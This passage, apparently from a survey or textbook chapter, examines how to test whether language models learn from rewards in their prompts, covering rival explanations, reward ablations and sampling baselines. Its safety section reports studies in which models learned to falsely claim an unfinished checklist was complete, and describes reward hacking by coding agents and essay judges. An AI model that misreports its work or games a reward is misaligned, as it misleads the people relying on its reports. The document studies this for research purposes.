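# Testing whether a language model does reinforcement learning in its context window

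## What in-context reinforcement learning is and what the tests must rule out

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a given prompt. In ordinary use the weights no longer change, but the model's behaviour can still change with the prompt. Examples in a prompt often make the model better at the task they illustrate, which researchers call in-context learning (ICL). In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a narrower effect in which a model with fixed weights makes better choices by using the rewards for its earlier choices, recorded in its prompt. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary language models do this or only appear to.

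Suppose a player has 100 presses on a machine with two buttons. Button A pays a coin on 70% of presses and button B on 40%, but the player doesn't know these rates. Each press is an *action*, the coin or its absence is the *reward*, and the player's rule for choosing the next press is a *policy*. If the first press of A pays nothing and the first press of B pays, a player who always presses the button with the better average so far will keep pressing B, because A's average stays at zero and B's stays above it. That player will collect about 40 coins, whereas always pressing A would have earned about 70. Avoiding this trap takes *exploration*, which means pressing a button that currently looks worse to learn more about it. The player also needs *exploitation*, pressing the button that looks best, to make money. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the family of methods that improve a policy from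 rewards, without anyone demonstrating the right action. In a *bandit task*, the player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the chosen arm.

An *attempt* is one complete try at a task. With the buttons, it is a single press. In a coding task, it is a whole program, and the reward might be the share of unit tests the program passes. In a simulated laboratory, it can be a long series of actions.

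Conventional RL stores what it learns in the weights. The policy π_θ(a | s) gives the probability of action a in situation s given weights θ, and after an attempt the algorithm adjusts θ to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In-context RL (ICRL) keeps θ fixed and gives the policy a second input, the *history* C, which holds the past attempts and their rewards. The model samples its next action from π_θ(a | s, C). After each attempt, a small program appends the attempt and its reward to C and sends the longer prompt to the model. Deleting C returns the model to its initial policy.

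The rule that turns histories into choices is therefore the same at attempt 50 as at attempt 1. "Learning" can only mean that this fixed rule produces better choices as the history grows. The tests must determine whether the rule responds to the rewards in the history or only to the attempts they are attached to.

### Where the term comes from

The idea is older than today's language models. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, on many small tasks. The network received its past actions and rewards as input and kept its internal state across several attempts at the same task. A conventional RL algorithm slowly adjusted the weights to maximise the total reward over all those attempts, so early exploration could raise that total by improving later attempts. Once trained, the network used only its internal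 state to adapt to new bandit tasks, and it handled them nearly as well as algorithms designed by hand for them. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, described the same arrangement as one RL algorithm training a network whose internal dynamics implement a second, separate RL algorithm. This line of work is known as meta-reinforcement learning.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues introduced the name "in-context reinforcement learning" six years later, in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They recorded the full learning histories of RL algorithms on many tasks, from the first clumsy attempts to competent play, and trained a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) to predict the next action in those records. On new tasks, the transformer improved from attempt to attempt with its weights fixed. A comparison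 transformer trained only on expert play, with rewards included, did poorly on their bandit task. So including rewards in the input was not enough to produce a reinforcement learner; the training data also had to show learning in progress.

An ordinary pretrained language model has had no such purpose-built training, so it would be surprising to find the same ability there. Researchers nevertheless apply the term "in-context reinforcement learning" to ordinary models, and they use it for rather different procedures. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a loop in which the model receives its reward, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) allows no written feedback, and the model sees only its earlier responses, their numerical rewards and a short instruction. In *TR-ICRL* (Jiang,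 Zuo and colleagues, 2026), the rewards come from a majority vote among the model's own answers to similar questions. A recent textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), uses the phrase "(apparent) reinforcement learning". The qualifier is justified, because for ordinary models the term has come to describe a prompting loop, whatever the model does with the rewards.

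### The duck test

Song and colleagues make the most explicit argument that ordinary language models do in-context reinforcement learning. They call it a duck test because it identifies reinforcement learning by how the model behaves. A reinforcement learner would show five signs: its reward would rise over attempts, it would trade exploration against exploitation, it would do better with more history, it would do worse with a short history, and it would do worse without the reward. The language models in their experiments show these signs, so Song and colleagues conclude that the models are probably doing reinforcement learning.

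A sign of RL is strong evidence only if it would probably be absent under a rival explanation. In Bayesian terms, each sign multiplies the odds in favour of RL by the ratio P(sign | RL) / P(sign | rival). If a rising score would appear 95% of the time under RL and 90% of the time under the rival, seeing the rise moves even odds to only about 1.06 to 1.

Several of the five signs do poorly by that standard. "More history helps" and "short history hurts" are nearly the same observation, so they should not count twice. The trade-off between exploration and exploitation is ambiguous in one of the two main versions of the prompt, because the instructions alternate between requesting a response unlike all earlier ones and requesting the best response in light of the highest-rewarded ones. Success rates oscillate, as they would for any model that follows instructions. The other version leaves the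 choice between exploring and exploiting to the model. More history also does not always help. Jiang and colleagues saw accuracy decline in the later steps of their procedure as the prompt filled up, and Qwen3-8B fell below its no-history baseline at steps six and ten on a benchmark of competition mathematics. The last sign, the loss from a missing reward, best separates reinforcement learning from the rival explanations, since most of them do not need a reward.

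### The rival explanations

*Repeated sampling with selection* can raise the best score without any learning. In best-of-N, a program draws N independent answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A model that solves a problem on 5% of tries has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of solving it at least once in 50 tries. The best score so far, called the *running maximum*, tends to rise with more tries even though the fiftieth answer is, on average, no better than the first.

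A model may also improve by *imitating the attempts in its prompt*. Past attempts at a task, even mediocre ones, show what an answer looks like and what it contains. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, contrast this account with RL. They argue that if the model does RL, an attempt's reward should control how likely the model is to repeat it, whereas if the model does ordinary ICL, showing the attempt should make it more likely whatever its reward. They call the repetition *replay*. As a precedent, they cite Min and colleagues (2022), who found that ICL still works when the labels on the examples are random.

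*Self-correction from prior knowledge* means that the model finds the error in an earlier attempt by itself. For example, a model that knows arithmetic can notice that a sum is wrong without seeing a reward of zero beside it. This alternative explanation is especially hard to rule out when the same model also supplies the rewards, as in some of Song and colleagues' experiments, because the rewards then add no outside information.

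The last explanation to rule out is *obedience to an instruction* to vary or improve. A model told to try something different does so, and some of its new answers will be better.

The table shows each account's predictions, which are idealised and follow from the definitions. "Reversed" means good attempts get low rewards and bad attempts get high ones.

| Test | Reinforcement learner | Repeated sampling with selection | Imitation of shown attempts | Self-correction from prior knowledge | Obedience to an instruction |
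|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the newest attempt, round by round | Rises | Flat; only the running maximum rises | Rises if on-task examples help | Rises, then levels off | Moves with the wording of the instruction |
| Reward removed or randomised in the prompt | Gain shrinks or vanishes | No change | Little change | Little change | Little change, unless the instruction mentions rewards |
| Reward reversed in the prompt | Choices shift towards bad attempts | No change | Little change | Little change | Little change, unless told to build on the highest reward |
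| Replay of a low-reward attempt | Falls because of the reward | Same as with no history | Rises because the prompt contains it | Falls if the model recognises the error, whatever the reward | Falls if told to vary, whatever the reward |
| Longer history | Helps | No effect | Helps up to a point | Helps little beyond recent attempts | Helps the model avoid repeats |
| Bandit task without hints | Tries the arms, then settles on the best | Same mix of arms throughout | Repeats the arms most common in the history | No better than chance | Varies if told to, without settling on the best |

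Reversing the reward separates the accounts most sharply, but it can't distinguish a reinforcement learner from a model instructed to build on its highest-rewarded attempt, because both will follow the reversed reward. The second model uses the reward only because it was instructed to, so an experimenter who wants to know about the model's own tendencies also has to run the test without that instruction.

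The accounts can also be true together. A model might mostly imitate and attend to rewards a little, in which case the size of each effect matters more than a yes-or-no verdict. Kwon and colleagues report roughly this mixture in the models they tested, none of which were among the largest.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim is that *the whole system improves through reward*. The system includes the program around the model, so best-of-N sampling qualifies even though the model doesn't learn, because the program uses the reward to select the best output.

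A stronger claim is that *the model itself uses the reward*. If it does, changing only the rewards in the prompt, while keeping the attempts the same, should shift the model's choices toward whatever is now rewarded more.

The most ambitious claim is that *the model runs a known RL algorithm*. One candidate is posterior sampling, which draws one hypothesis about the task from the current beliefs and acts as if that hypothesis were true. This claim predicts particular choices after particular histories, so a rising performance curve is far from enough to establish it.

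Evidence for one claim does not automatically support another. Song and colleagues argue that in networks trained for ICRL, such as the transformer of Laskin and colleagues, the forward pass (the computation that produces the next output) seems to implement some RL algorithm. For ordinary language models, however, their five signs are evidence about the system and, less securely, about the model's use of the reward. A model can also respond to rewards in the right direction but so weakly that its scores hardly benefit. ICRL as defined above requires both that the model uses the reward and that its choices improve because it does.

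### Why the answer matters for safety

Developers test a model before release and expect it to behave much the same afterwards. If the model adapts to rewards in its prompt, a flawed reward can lead it towards unwanted behaviour after release, without retraining or a new version to test.

McKee-Reid and colleagues gave an early demonstration with gpt-4o, gpt-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini, all now long surpassed by newer models. In one task, a user asks the model to confirm that a checklist is complete before an expensive training run. Some items are not done, but the model earns the high reward only if it falsely claims that they are. After each low-reward attempt, the researchers used the prompt to tell the model its reward and ask it to reflect on how to do better. gpt-4o-mini never gamed the task in 10,000 independent attempts, but did so in 2% of runs with this feedback. For the other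 models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%.

Repeated sampling cannot explain the gpt-4o-mini result. The model failed all 10,000 single attempts, which puts its success rate per attempt below about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed in at most 0.3% of runs. But the comparison does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the request to reflect, which by itself hints that the honest answer was unwelcome. The tasks were also extreme by design, since only gaming could earn a high reward. On the most serious task, which required editing the reward function itself, the loop alone never led the model to succeed.

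Later work suggests that newer models still have this problem. In *COBALT* (2026), coding models that received incorrect test results still showed considerable reward hacking, the pursuit of a high score at the expense of the intended task. Reward hacking can also occur without a history of rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), frontier models without any task-specific training scored well on the visible reward but did worse on hidden safety objectives. Best-of-N has the same weakness. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), stronger selection on a flawed reward first raises true quality and then lowers it.

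The right defence against reward hacking depends on the mechanism behind it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares reward hacking through weights, selection and prompt text, and finds that some defences transfer directly between them while others are only analogies. If selection produces the gain, developers should examine the program that does the selecting. If the model responds to rewards in its prompt, they also have to control what enters the history.

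## Running the feedback loop and comparing it with repeated sampling

The simplest test is to run the loop and see whether it solves more than the same number of independent tries. Song and colleagues did this with puzzles, creative writing, simulated science experiments and competition mathematics. Their procedure needs a language model, a task description, a way to score attempts, a short instruction and an empty list for the history. Each round goes like this:

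1. The program joins the history, the task description and the instruction into one prompt.
2. The model writes one attempt.
3. The reward function gives the attempt a number, or gives each of its steps a number.
4. The program writes the word "Reward" and the number next to whatever they score, and adds the result to the history.
5. The next round starts with the longer history, up to the limit of the model's context window.

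Song and colleagues left out written criticism, summaries and any filtering of bad attempts, so an improvement has to come from the attempts, the numbers or the instruction. The instruction complicates this because it alternates between exploration and exploitation in the *preset* variant and lets the model choose between them in the *autonomous* variant.

### Choosing the task, the reward and the score

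The task should have many possible answers, because a player who never repeats an answer needs at most n − 1 corrections to solve an n-option multiple-choice question (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*). The Game of 24 avoids this problem. The player must make 24 from four numbers, using each number once, by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. Solutions are hard to find, but a few lines of code can check them. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the game as a test for language models, using 100 fairly hard puzzles from a website that sorts them by human solving time.

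The reward can come from the environment, a separate scoring model, or the same model with a different prompt. Song and colleagues used all three.

The position of the reward in the prompt determines how much the model can work out from it. In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 writes its solution in steps, and a second call to GPT-4.1 scores each step by whether the remaining numbers can still make 24 (3 for sure, 1 for likely, 0 for impossible). The program puts each score directly after its step. In one sample attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model computes 9 + 10 = 19 and then 19 − 13 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. Both steps earn a 3. The model then computes 6 + 4 = 10, which earns a 0. From this record, the model could see with little or no reinforcement learning that the last step should have been 6 × 4. A single 0 at the end of the attempt would not have shown which step was wrong.

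In creative writing, the whole passage gets one score. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science experiments, the model gets a reward after each action that completes a subgoal.

The experimenter must also decide whether to report the score of the newest attempt or the running maximum.

### What the loop achieved

Song and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that newer ones have long overtaken, on 100 Game of 24 puzzles, with 50 attempts at each. They compared the loop with best-of-N and with two methods that use written feedback. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer and revises it. In Reflexion, the model writes a reflection on each scored attempt and reads its reflections before the next attempt.

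| Method | What the model has in its prompt besides the task | Attempts | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short answer | Nothing | 1 | 6% |
| One long answer with retries inside it | Nothing | 1 | 47% |
| Best-of-N | Nothing | 50 | 49% |
| Self-Refine | Earlier answers and its own criticism | 50 | 47% |
| Reflexion | Its own reflections | 50 | 44% |
| Loop, autonomous variant | Earlier attempts and rewards | 50 | 84% |
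| Loop, preset variant | Earlier attempts and rewards | 50 | 90% |

With 100 puzzles, each percentage has a standard error of roughly two to five points. The difference between the two variants of the loop could be noise, and so could the differences among best-of-N, Self-Refine and Reflexion. The 41-point gap between the preset variant and best-of-N is far too large to be noise.

The standard prompt forbids a second try within an answer, while the long-answer prompt asks the model to keep retrying. One long answer scored 47%, about as well as 50 short ones, so GPT-4.1 could already find and fix many of its errors without any reward. A high score on this game is also not in itself a sign of RL. Yao and colleagues got 74% from the older GPT-4 with a program that kept the five most promising partial solutions at each step, and *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports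 up to 98% for GPT-4 with another kind of guided search.

For the creative writing task, the model had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence unrelated to the others. A language-model judge then compared the passages in pairs, with a correction for length. It preferred the loop's passages to Reflexion's in 59% of comparisons, to single long-reasoning answers in 78%, to Self-Refine's in 86% and to best-of-N's in 94%. This is better evidence than the puzzle result in one respect, because the loop's advantage can't come from picking its best passage afterwards. Song and colleagues entered the loop's fiftieth passage, whatever its reward, but the highest-rewarded of 50 for Reflexion and best-of-N.

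On the 30 ScienceWorld tasks, GPT-4.1 mini reached an average running maximum of 88 points out of 100 with the preset variant of the loop and 87 with the autonomous one. Self-Refine reached 83, best-of-N 75 and Reflexion 74. On the most recent attempt, the loop's lead over the other methods grew to about 20%.

The mathematics results are much less one-sided. Song and colleagues tested open-weight models on AIME and HMMT, two difficult American competitions for high-school students, using rewards from a separate scoring model. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

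| Model and competition | One answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 22.5 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 9.1 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, AIME | 66.6 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, HMMT | 52.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, AIME | 17.6 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 35.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, HMMT | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
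| Phi-4, AIME | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Phi-4, HMMT | 5.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

In four of the eight rows, the loop ties or trails the better of its rivals. Its only outright loss, in thinking mode on AIME, is probably a difference of one problem, because most of the scores are multiples of one thirtieth. But the loop has no advantage on either competition in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before it answers, and that setting is the closest to how the strongest models of 2026 work. With Phi-4, Self-Refine also narrowly beat the loop at creative writing (52% to 48%). More importantly, the mathematics comparison has no best-of-N baseline, so repeated tries alone might explain much of the improvement over a single answer.

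Kwon and colleagues compared the loop with repeated sampling on a newer model, Qwen-3.5-9B. They ran 50 rounds on two sets of Python programming problems and ten on ScienceWorld, and plotted the score of each new attempt. The loop stayed clearly above independent sampling on all three benchmarks. Repeated sampling can't produce that result, so the history must have helped. But it helped nearly as much when the rewards were false, which is evidence against RL.

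The advantage also depends on the model. In a second experiment, Kwon and colleagues showed six models a fixed history of five attempts with their true rewards. In 59% of the 360 pairs of a model and a programming problem, the model did no better with the history than when sampling without it. The figure was 83% for Qwen-3-4B, but for GPT-5-mini it was 23% on one set of problems and 47% on the other. Some of these failures may be ceiling effects, since a model that always solves a problem cannot improve on it.

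### Why the best score so far rises without learning

If one independent try solves a problem with probability p, k tries solve it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the running maximum rises without any learning. The size of the rise is harder to predict. GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the puzzles with one short answer. If each try had a 6% chance of solving any given puzzle, 50 tries would solve 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%, of the puzzles, which is more than the loop achieved. Best-of-N solved 49%. Sampling error in the 6% can't explain the difference, since even a true rate of 3% would give 78%.

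The puzzles must therefore differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of them have a 12% chance of being solved per try and the other half have a 0% chance. The average is still 6%, but 50 tries now solve just under 50% of the puzzles, because extra tries don't help with the impossible half. The real distribution is surely less tidy, but because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, any spread in difficulty lowers the share of puzzles solved below the figure the formula gives for the average success rate.

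The average success rate per try can even misrank two methods on how many problems they solve over many tries. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 7.3% of the puzzles per try when it answered directly and 4.0% when it wrote out intermediate steps. When they counted the best of 100 tries, direct answers solved 33% and stepwise answers 49%. Stepwise answers failed more often, but their successes were spread over more puzzles. An experimenter who wants a best-of-50 baseline therefore has to draw 50 answers for each problem.

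Repeated sampling can also produce what looks like a learning curve. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) show in *More Bang for the Buck* that if the density of problems with success chance p behaves like p^(α−1) for small p, the share still unsolved after k tries falls roughly as k^(−α) when k is large. In practice α is usually below 1. With α = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many tries. The solved share therefore rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly without stopping, as people expect of a learner.

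### Making the comparison fair

An experimenter should always plot the newest attempt's score next to the running maximum. For n problems, the newest attempt's score is the average over i of s_(i,k), the score on problem i at attempt k. Under independent sampling, this average stays flat across attempts, apart from noise. Song and colleagues publish both kinds of plot, but their headline figures for the Game of 24 are running maxima. In the preset variant, the instruction alternates between rounds, so the experimenter should compare only rounds with the same instruction.

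Solved problems have to stay in the experiment. If each run stops at its first success, the later attempts come only from unsolved problems, which tend to be harder, so the average can fall even while the model improves. In the example where half the puzzles are impossible, ten failures in a row reduce the chance that a puzzle is solvable from 50% to about 22%, and the chance that the next try succeeds from 6% to about 2.6%.

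That decline provides another test that works even on runs that stopped early. Among the problems still unsolved after k attempts, the experimenter measures the share that attempt k + 1 solves. Under independent sampling, the expected share falls or stays level as k grows, whatever the mix of difficulties. If the measured share clearly rises, the attempts are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

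Both methods also rely on the true checker to select the best answer. Song and colleagues describe this as making the best-of-N baseline stronger, but it helps the loop too, since the running maximum uses the checker to identify which of the loop's 50 attempts was right. The comparison is fair, but a user without a checker wouldn't get 90% from the loop's final answer.

Fifty attempts in the loop also cost more than 50 independent attempts in best-of-N, because the model reads all its earlier attempts before each new one. By the last round it has read 1,225 copies of them (0 + 1 + … + 49). Song and colleagues compared the methods at equal dollar cost on ScienceWorld, and the loop still did better. The sampling baseline can also be made more efficient. Meir and colleagues prove that, when a checker is available and the budget covers many problems, the best way to allocate independent attempts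 is to try each unsolved problem once, drop the solved ones and repeat.

Stechly and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with GPT-4, on 100 problems from each of four domains. In one condition, the only feedback from a sound checker was that the answer was wrong, and the next prompt included all the model's earlier answers. In the other, the model received only the original prompt each time. Both conditions allowed up to 15 attempts per problem.

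| Task | One answer | History with right-or-wrong feedback | Independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks) | 40% | 60% | 68% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 4% | 10% | 9% |

The history helped in two domains and hurt in two, and none of the differences is large for samples of 100. These results are compatible with those of Song and colleagues, because each run ended at the first correct answer, so the history contained only failures. A learner had no success to build on and no way to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Graded rewards, such as the step scores in the Game of 24, provide much more information. More detailed feedback helped greatly in ordinary Blocksworld, where naming the first faulty step raised the result to 87%, but made little difference elsewhere.

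### When the model scores its own attempts

When a model scores its own attempt, as in the Game of 24 and creative writing, the reward adds no outside information. It can still help, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. A model may end a solution with 6 + 4 = 10 and yet, when asked, correctly say that 4 and 6 can make 24. The scoring call uses extra computation on that question, and the program puts the result in the context for the next attempt. Song and colleagues expect rewards from outside the model to allow higher performance.

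How much a self-assigned reward adds depends on how accurate the judge is. Even a judge that rejects most wrong answers can accept more wrong answers than right ones if right answers are rare. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted 10.4% of wrong answers to the Game of 24 and rejected 20.7% of right ones. If 50 out of 1,000 answers were right, such a judge would accept about 40 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so fewer than three in ten accepted answers would be right. When they let GPT-4 criticise its own answers and decide when to stop, its success rate fell from 5% to 3%. GPT-4.1's step scores may well be more reliable, since it is a newer model and its task is easier.

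Pooling several samples by majority vote, as Jiang and colleagues do with eight per practice question, can make the model's own judgement more dependable. But the vote rewards a wrong answer whenever that answer is the most common one. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 8% to about 19% on the 2024 AIME with this method. The procedure also chooses the final answer by vote, so the right baseline is a vote of the same size without the history.

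The attempts should be evaluated with at least one score that wasn't used as feedback. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), for example, GPT-3.5 revised college application essays over five rounds, with a second instance of GPT-3.5 as the judge. Human annotators then rated the essays on the same scale, one essay at a time. The judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but the human ratings eventually rose too.

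When GPT-3.5 rated each essay without the preceding conversation, its scores stayed close to the human scores, so the problem wasn't simply that a language model did the judging. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the history. A judge should therefore see only the attempt, as it does in Song and colleagues' scoring prompts.

Song and colleagues also kept the reward separate from the final score where they could. In the Game of 24, an arithmetic program counted the successes, and the model never saw its results. In creative writing, the reward was a coherence score from 1 to 10 relative to a fixed sample paragraph, while the final evaluation used the pairwise comparison. These two measures differ, since Self-Refine at first scored about as well as the loop on coherence but lost 86% of the pairwise comparisons. Both judges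 were language models, though, so they could share preferences that human readers don't have. In ScienceWorld, the reward and the final score are identical, but this is less of a concern because the task is to complete the subgoals.

### Abstracts the model had never seen

Song and colleagues designed one experiment specifically to separate learning from search. They took 30 scientific papers published after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1 mini, gave the model only the titles and asked it to write the abstracts. The reward was *ROUGE-recall*, the share of the real abstract that also appears in the generated one. In its simplest form, which counts single words, it is

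ROUGE-recall = (words of the real abstract matched by the generated one) / (words in the real abstract).

The best of 1,024 independent abstracts scored 0.44. Self-Refine reached 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46, and both soon stopped improving. The feedback loop kept improving over 200 rounds and reached 0.59. Song and colleagues conclude that the model learned from the external reward, since it could not have memorised the abstracts.

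The simplest rival explanation, selecting the best of many independent drafts, cannot account for the score of 0.59, because the reward came from outside the model and the baseline had five times as many tries. The score does not show that the model recovered the content of the papers, though, because ROUGE-recall is easy to raise in other ways.

Length is the most obvious one. If the real abstract has 200 words, a 100-word draft can match at most half of them, while a 400-word draft could match them all with no penalty for the extra words. A model could therefore raise its score just by writing more. If it wrote more because longer drafts had earned higher rewards, it used the reward, but it learned about the scoring rule rather than the paper. If its drafts grew because it merged material from earlier ones, it didn't need the reward. Self-Refine also revised earlier drafts, and its score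 stayed at 0.45, which is some evidence against this second explanation, but its prompts were different. A length limit would settle the matter, and so would reporting *precision*, the share of the generated words that appear in the real abstract, because padding lowers it.

Common vocabulary could also inflate the score. Abstracts in one field share many words, such as "model", "results" and "propose", besides ordinary words like "the" and "of". A draft that uses more of these words will match almost any abstract better. To measure this effect, an experimenter could score every draft against a second abstract, taken from another paper in the same field. Any improvement that shows up in both scores is not specific to the target abstract.

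The hardest explanation to exclude is keep-the-best editing, in which the model copies the highest-scoring draft in its history and changes a few phrases each round. Only changes that happen to match the real abstract are kept, so small gains add up over 200 rounds. Best-of-N can't accumulate gains this way because every draft starts from scratch. If the scores of independent drafts follow a normal distribution, the best of 200 is on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,024 only about 3.2. Best-of-N is therefore a weak baseline for a method that edits, even when N is very large.

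A stronger baseline would be a program that runs the editing loop without showing the model any rewards. It would give the model the best draft so far, ask for a revision and keep the revision only if it scored higher. If this program also reached 0.59, using the rewards only to select drafts would be enough to get that score, and the experiment would give no reason to think the model learned from seeing them.

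Song and colleagues do not report this control or a reward ablation for the abstracts. They tested setting all rewards to zero only on the Game of 24, creative writing and ScienceWorld. If the abstracts improve because the model lengthens them or merges earlier material, they should still improve with random rewards. If the model instead works by editing the highest-scoring draft, random rewards would prevent it from identifying that draft.

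## Removing, randomising or reversing the reward

A reward ablation runs the same loop with the reward removed or falsified. If the scores stay the same, the improvement didn't depend on the reward, and if they fall, something in the loop depended on it. Three groups have run this test on ordinary language models. Their results conflict, partly because the groups altered the reward in different ways and at different points in the loop.

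### What each version tests

Suppose the history holds three programs that passed 90%, 50% and 10% of their unit tests.

| Version | Rewards in the prompt | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | (Reference condition) |
| Omitted | None | Does the model do better with rewards than without them? |
| All zero | 0, 0, 0 | How does the model respond to a record of uniform failure? |
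| Random | For example 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 | Do the rewards have to match the attempts? |
| Reversed | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | Does the model follow the rewards when they point the wrong way? |
| Reversed for one attempt | 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 | Does an attempt's reward change what the model does with that attempt? |

Reversal replaces each reward r with r_max + r_min − r, so on a scale from 0 to 1 a reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1.

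Removing the reward also shortens the prompt and leaves an instruction to aim for higher rewards with nothing to refer to. Removal therefore isolates the effect of the reward less well than it appears to.

Setting every reward to zero labels every attempt a failure, which leaving the rewards out does not do. In the Game of 24 attempt described earlier, the good first step earned a 3. Replacing the 3 with a 0 gives the model false information, and a model that acts on it will abandon a promising line. It could then score lower than it would with no rewards at all. Testing the model both with zeros and without rewards lets an experimenter separate the harm done by false information from the loss of true information.

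Random rewards keep the format of the prompt but break the link between rewards and attempts. The experimenter can shuffle the true rewards within each history or draw new ones from the pool of all rewards. Some of the random rewards will match the true ones by chance. If 90% of attempts earn a 1 and the rest a 0, a random draw matches the true reward 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so the ablation leaves most rewards unchanged.

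Reversal has a similar weakness. If all the attempts in a history earned a 1, there is no ranking to reverse, and the formula turns every reward into a 0. At a 90% success rate, this happens to 59% of histories with five attempts (0.9⁵). Both versions therefore need tasks on which the attempts earn clearly different rewards.

An experimenter can reverse the reward for a single attempt, leave the rest of the history truthful, and measure whether the model becomes more or less likely to repeat that attempt. Kwon and colleagues found shifts in the direction expected from reinforcement learning, but the shifts were small compared with the effect of showing the attempt at all.

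Each of these tests can fail if the history reveals the outcome in some other way. A Game of 24 attempt that ends in 10 has visibly failed, whether or not a reward is shown beside it. The ScienceWorld records in Song and colleagues' prompts include the message "Task Failed" as well as the rewards. If such clues stay in the prompt, a model can do well without the reward while still using information about whether earlier attempts succeeded.

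### Three places where the reward can enter

The reward can enter the loop as *text* that the model reads in its prompt. The program can also use it as a *filter*, storing only well-rewarded attempts, or for *selection*, choosing the best attempt as the final answer.

A model that ignores every reward in its prompt can still benefit from the filter and from selection. Suppose such a model sorts bank customers' questions into categories and is right 15% of the time. If the program stores only the right answers, the history becomes a set of correctly labelled examples, and the model can improve by ordinary in-context learning. Choosing the best of several answers, as in best-of-N, also helps.

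Suppose an experimenter removes the reward from all three places and the score collapses. The model that ignores rewards would show the same collapse, because it has lost its filter and its selection. This result shows that the system needs the reward, but not that the model reads it. To test whether the model reads the reward, the experimenter has to change the reward in the text and leave the filter and the selection unchanged.

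*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) tested both the text and the filter, so it helps to show where the effect comes from. The main comparisons in the three studies differ as follows.

| Comparison | Text | Filter | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues: true or zero rewards | Changes | None | Same in both conditions |
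| Monea and colleagues: all attempts, with or without rewards | Changes | None | None |
| Monea and colleagues: correct attempts only, or all attempts | True in both conditions | Changes | None |
| Kwon and colleagues: true, omitted, random or reversed rewards | Changes | None | None |

### A drop with all-zero rewards

Song and colleagues set every reward to zero in the Game of 24, creative writing and ScienceWorld. They report that performance dropped and show the drop in learning curves, but they don't state its size or test its significance. The models were GPT-4.1 and, for ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1 mini.

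The comparison changes only the text, so neither a filter nor best-of-N selection can explain the drop, but false information might. Zero rewards mark good steps as failures along with bad ones. They also conflict with the loop's instructions to use earlier attempts to achieve higher rewards, because when every attempt has a zero, the model has no best attempt to build on. The drop could therefore come from the loss of useful rewards or from the misleading effect of false ones, and the experiment can't separate the two.

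In the Game of 24 and creative writing, the model scores its own attempts, so it could in principle recover a missing score by judging the attempt again. The ablation should therefore hurt performance less. A drop despite this suggests that the model either doesn't repeat the judgement unprompted or does but follows the zeros instead.

Song and colleagues put more weight on another condition, in which the model saw no rewards and was only told to write something different from its earlier attempts. The model did much worse in this condition than in the full loop, even on the running maximum. They conclude that the loop does more than generate varied answers and keep the best. That seems right, but the difference doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone, because the instruction changed too.

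They also tested whether attention inside Qwen3-32B tracked the reward. For each of 100 writing tasks, they took five earlier attempts and gave each a random reward of 1 or 10. They then measured how much weight each attention head, a component that weights earlier parts of the prompt, gave to each attempt, using the same prompt with every reward set to 1 as a baseline. Attention correlated significantly with the reward in 597 of 2,048 heads (29%), compared with about 5% expected by chance. Of these, 249 gave more weight to attempts with high rewards and 348 to attempts with low ones.

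This is good evidence that the numbers affect the model's internal processing, but weaker evidence about its choices. With 500 observations per head, a correlation as small as 0.09 is statistically significant but accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attention. The experiment also lacks a control to test whether the same numbers would also shift attention under an irrelevant heading, such as "Page".

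### Large effects in classification

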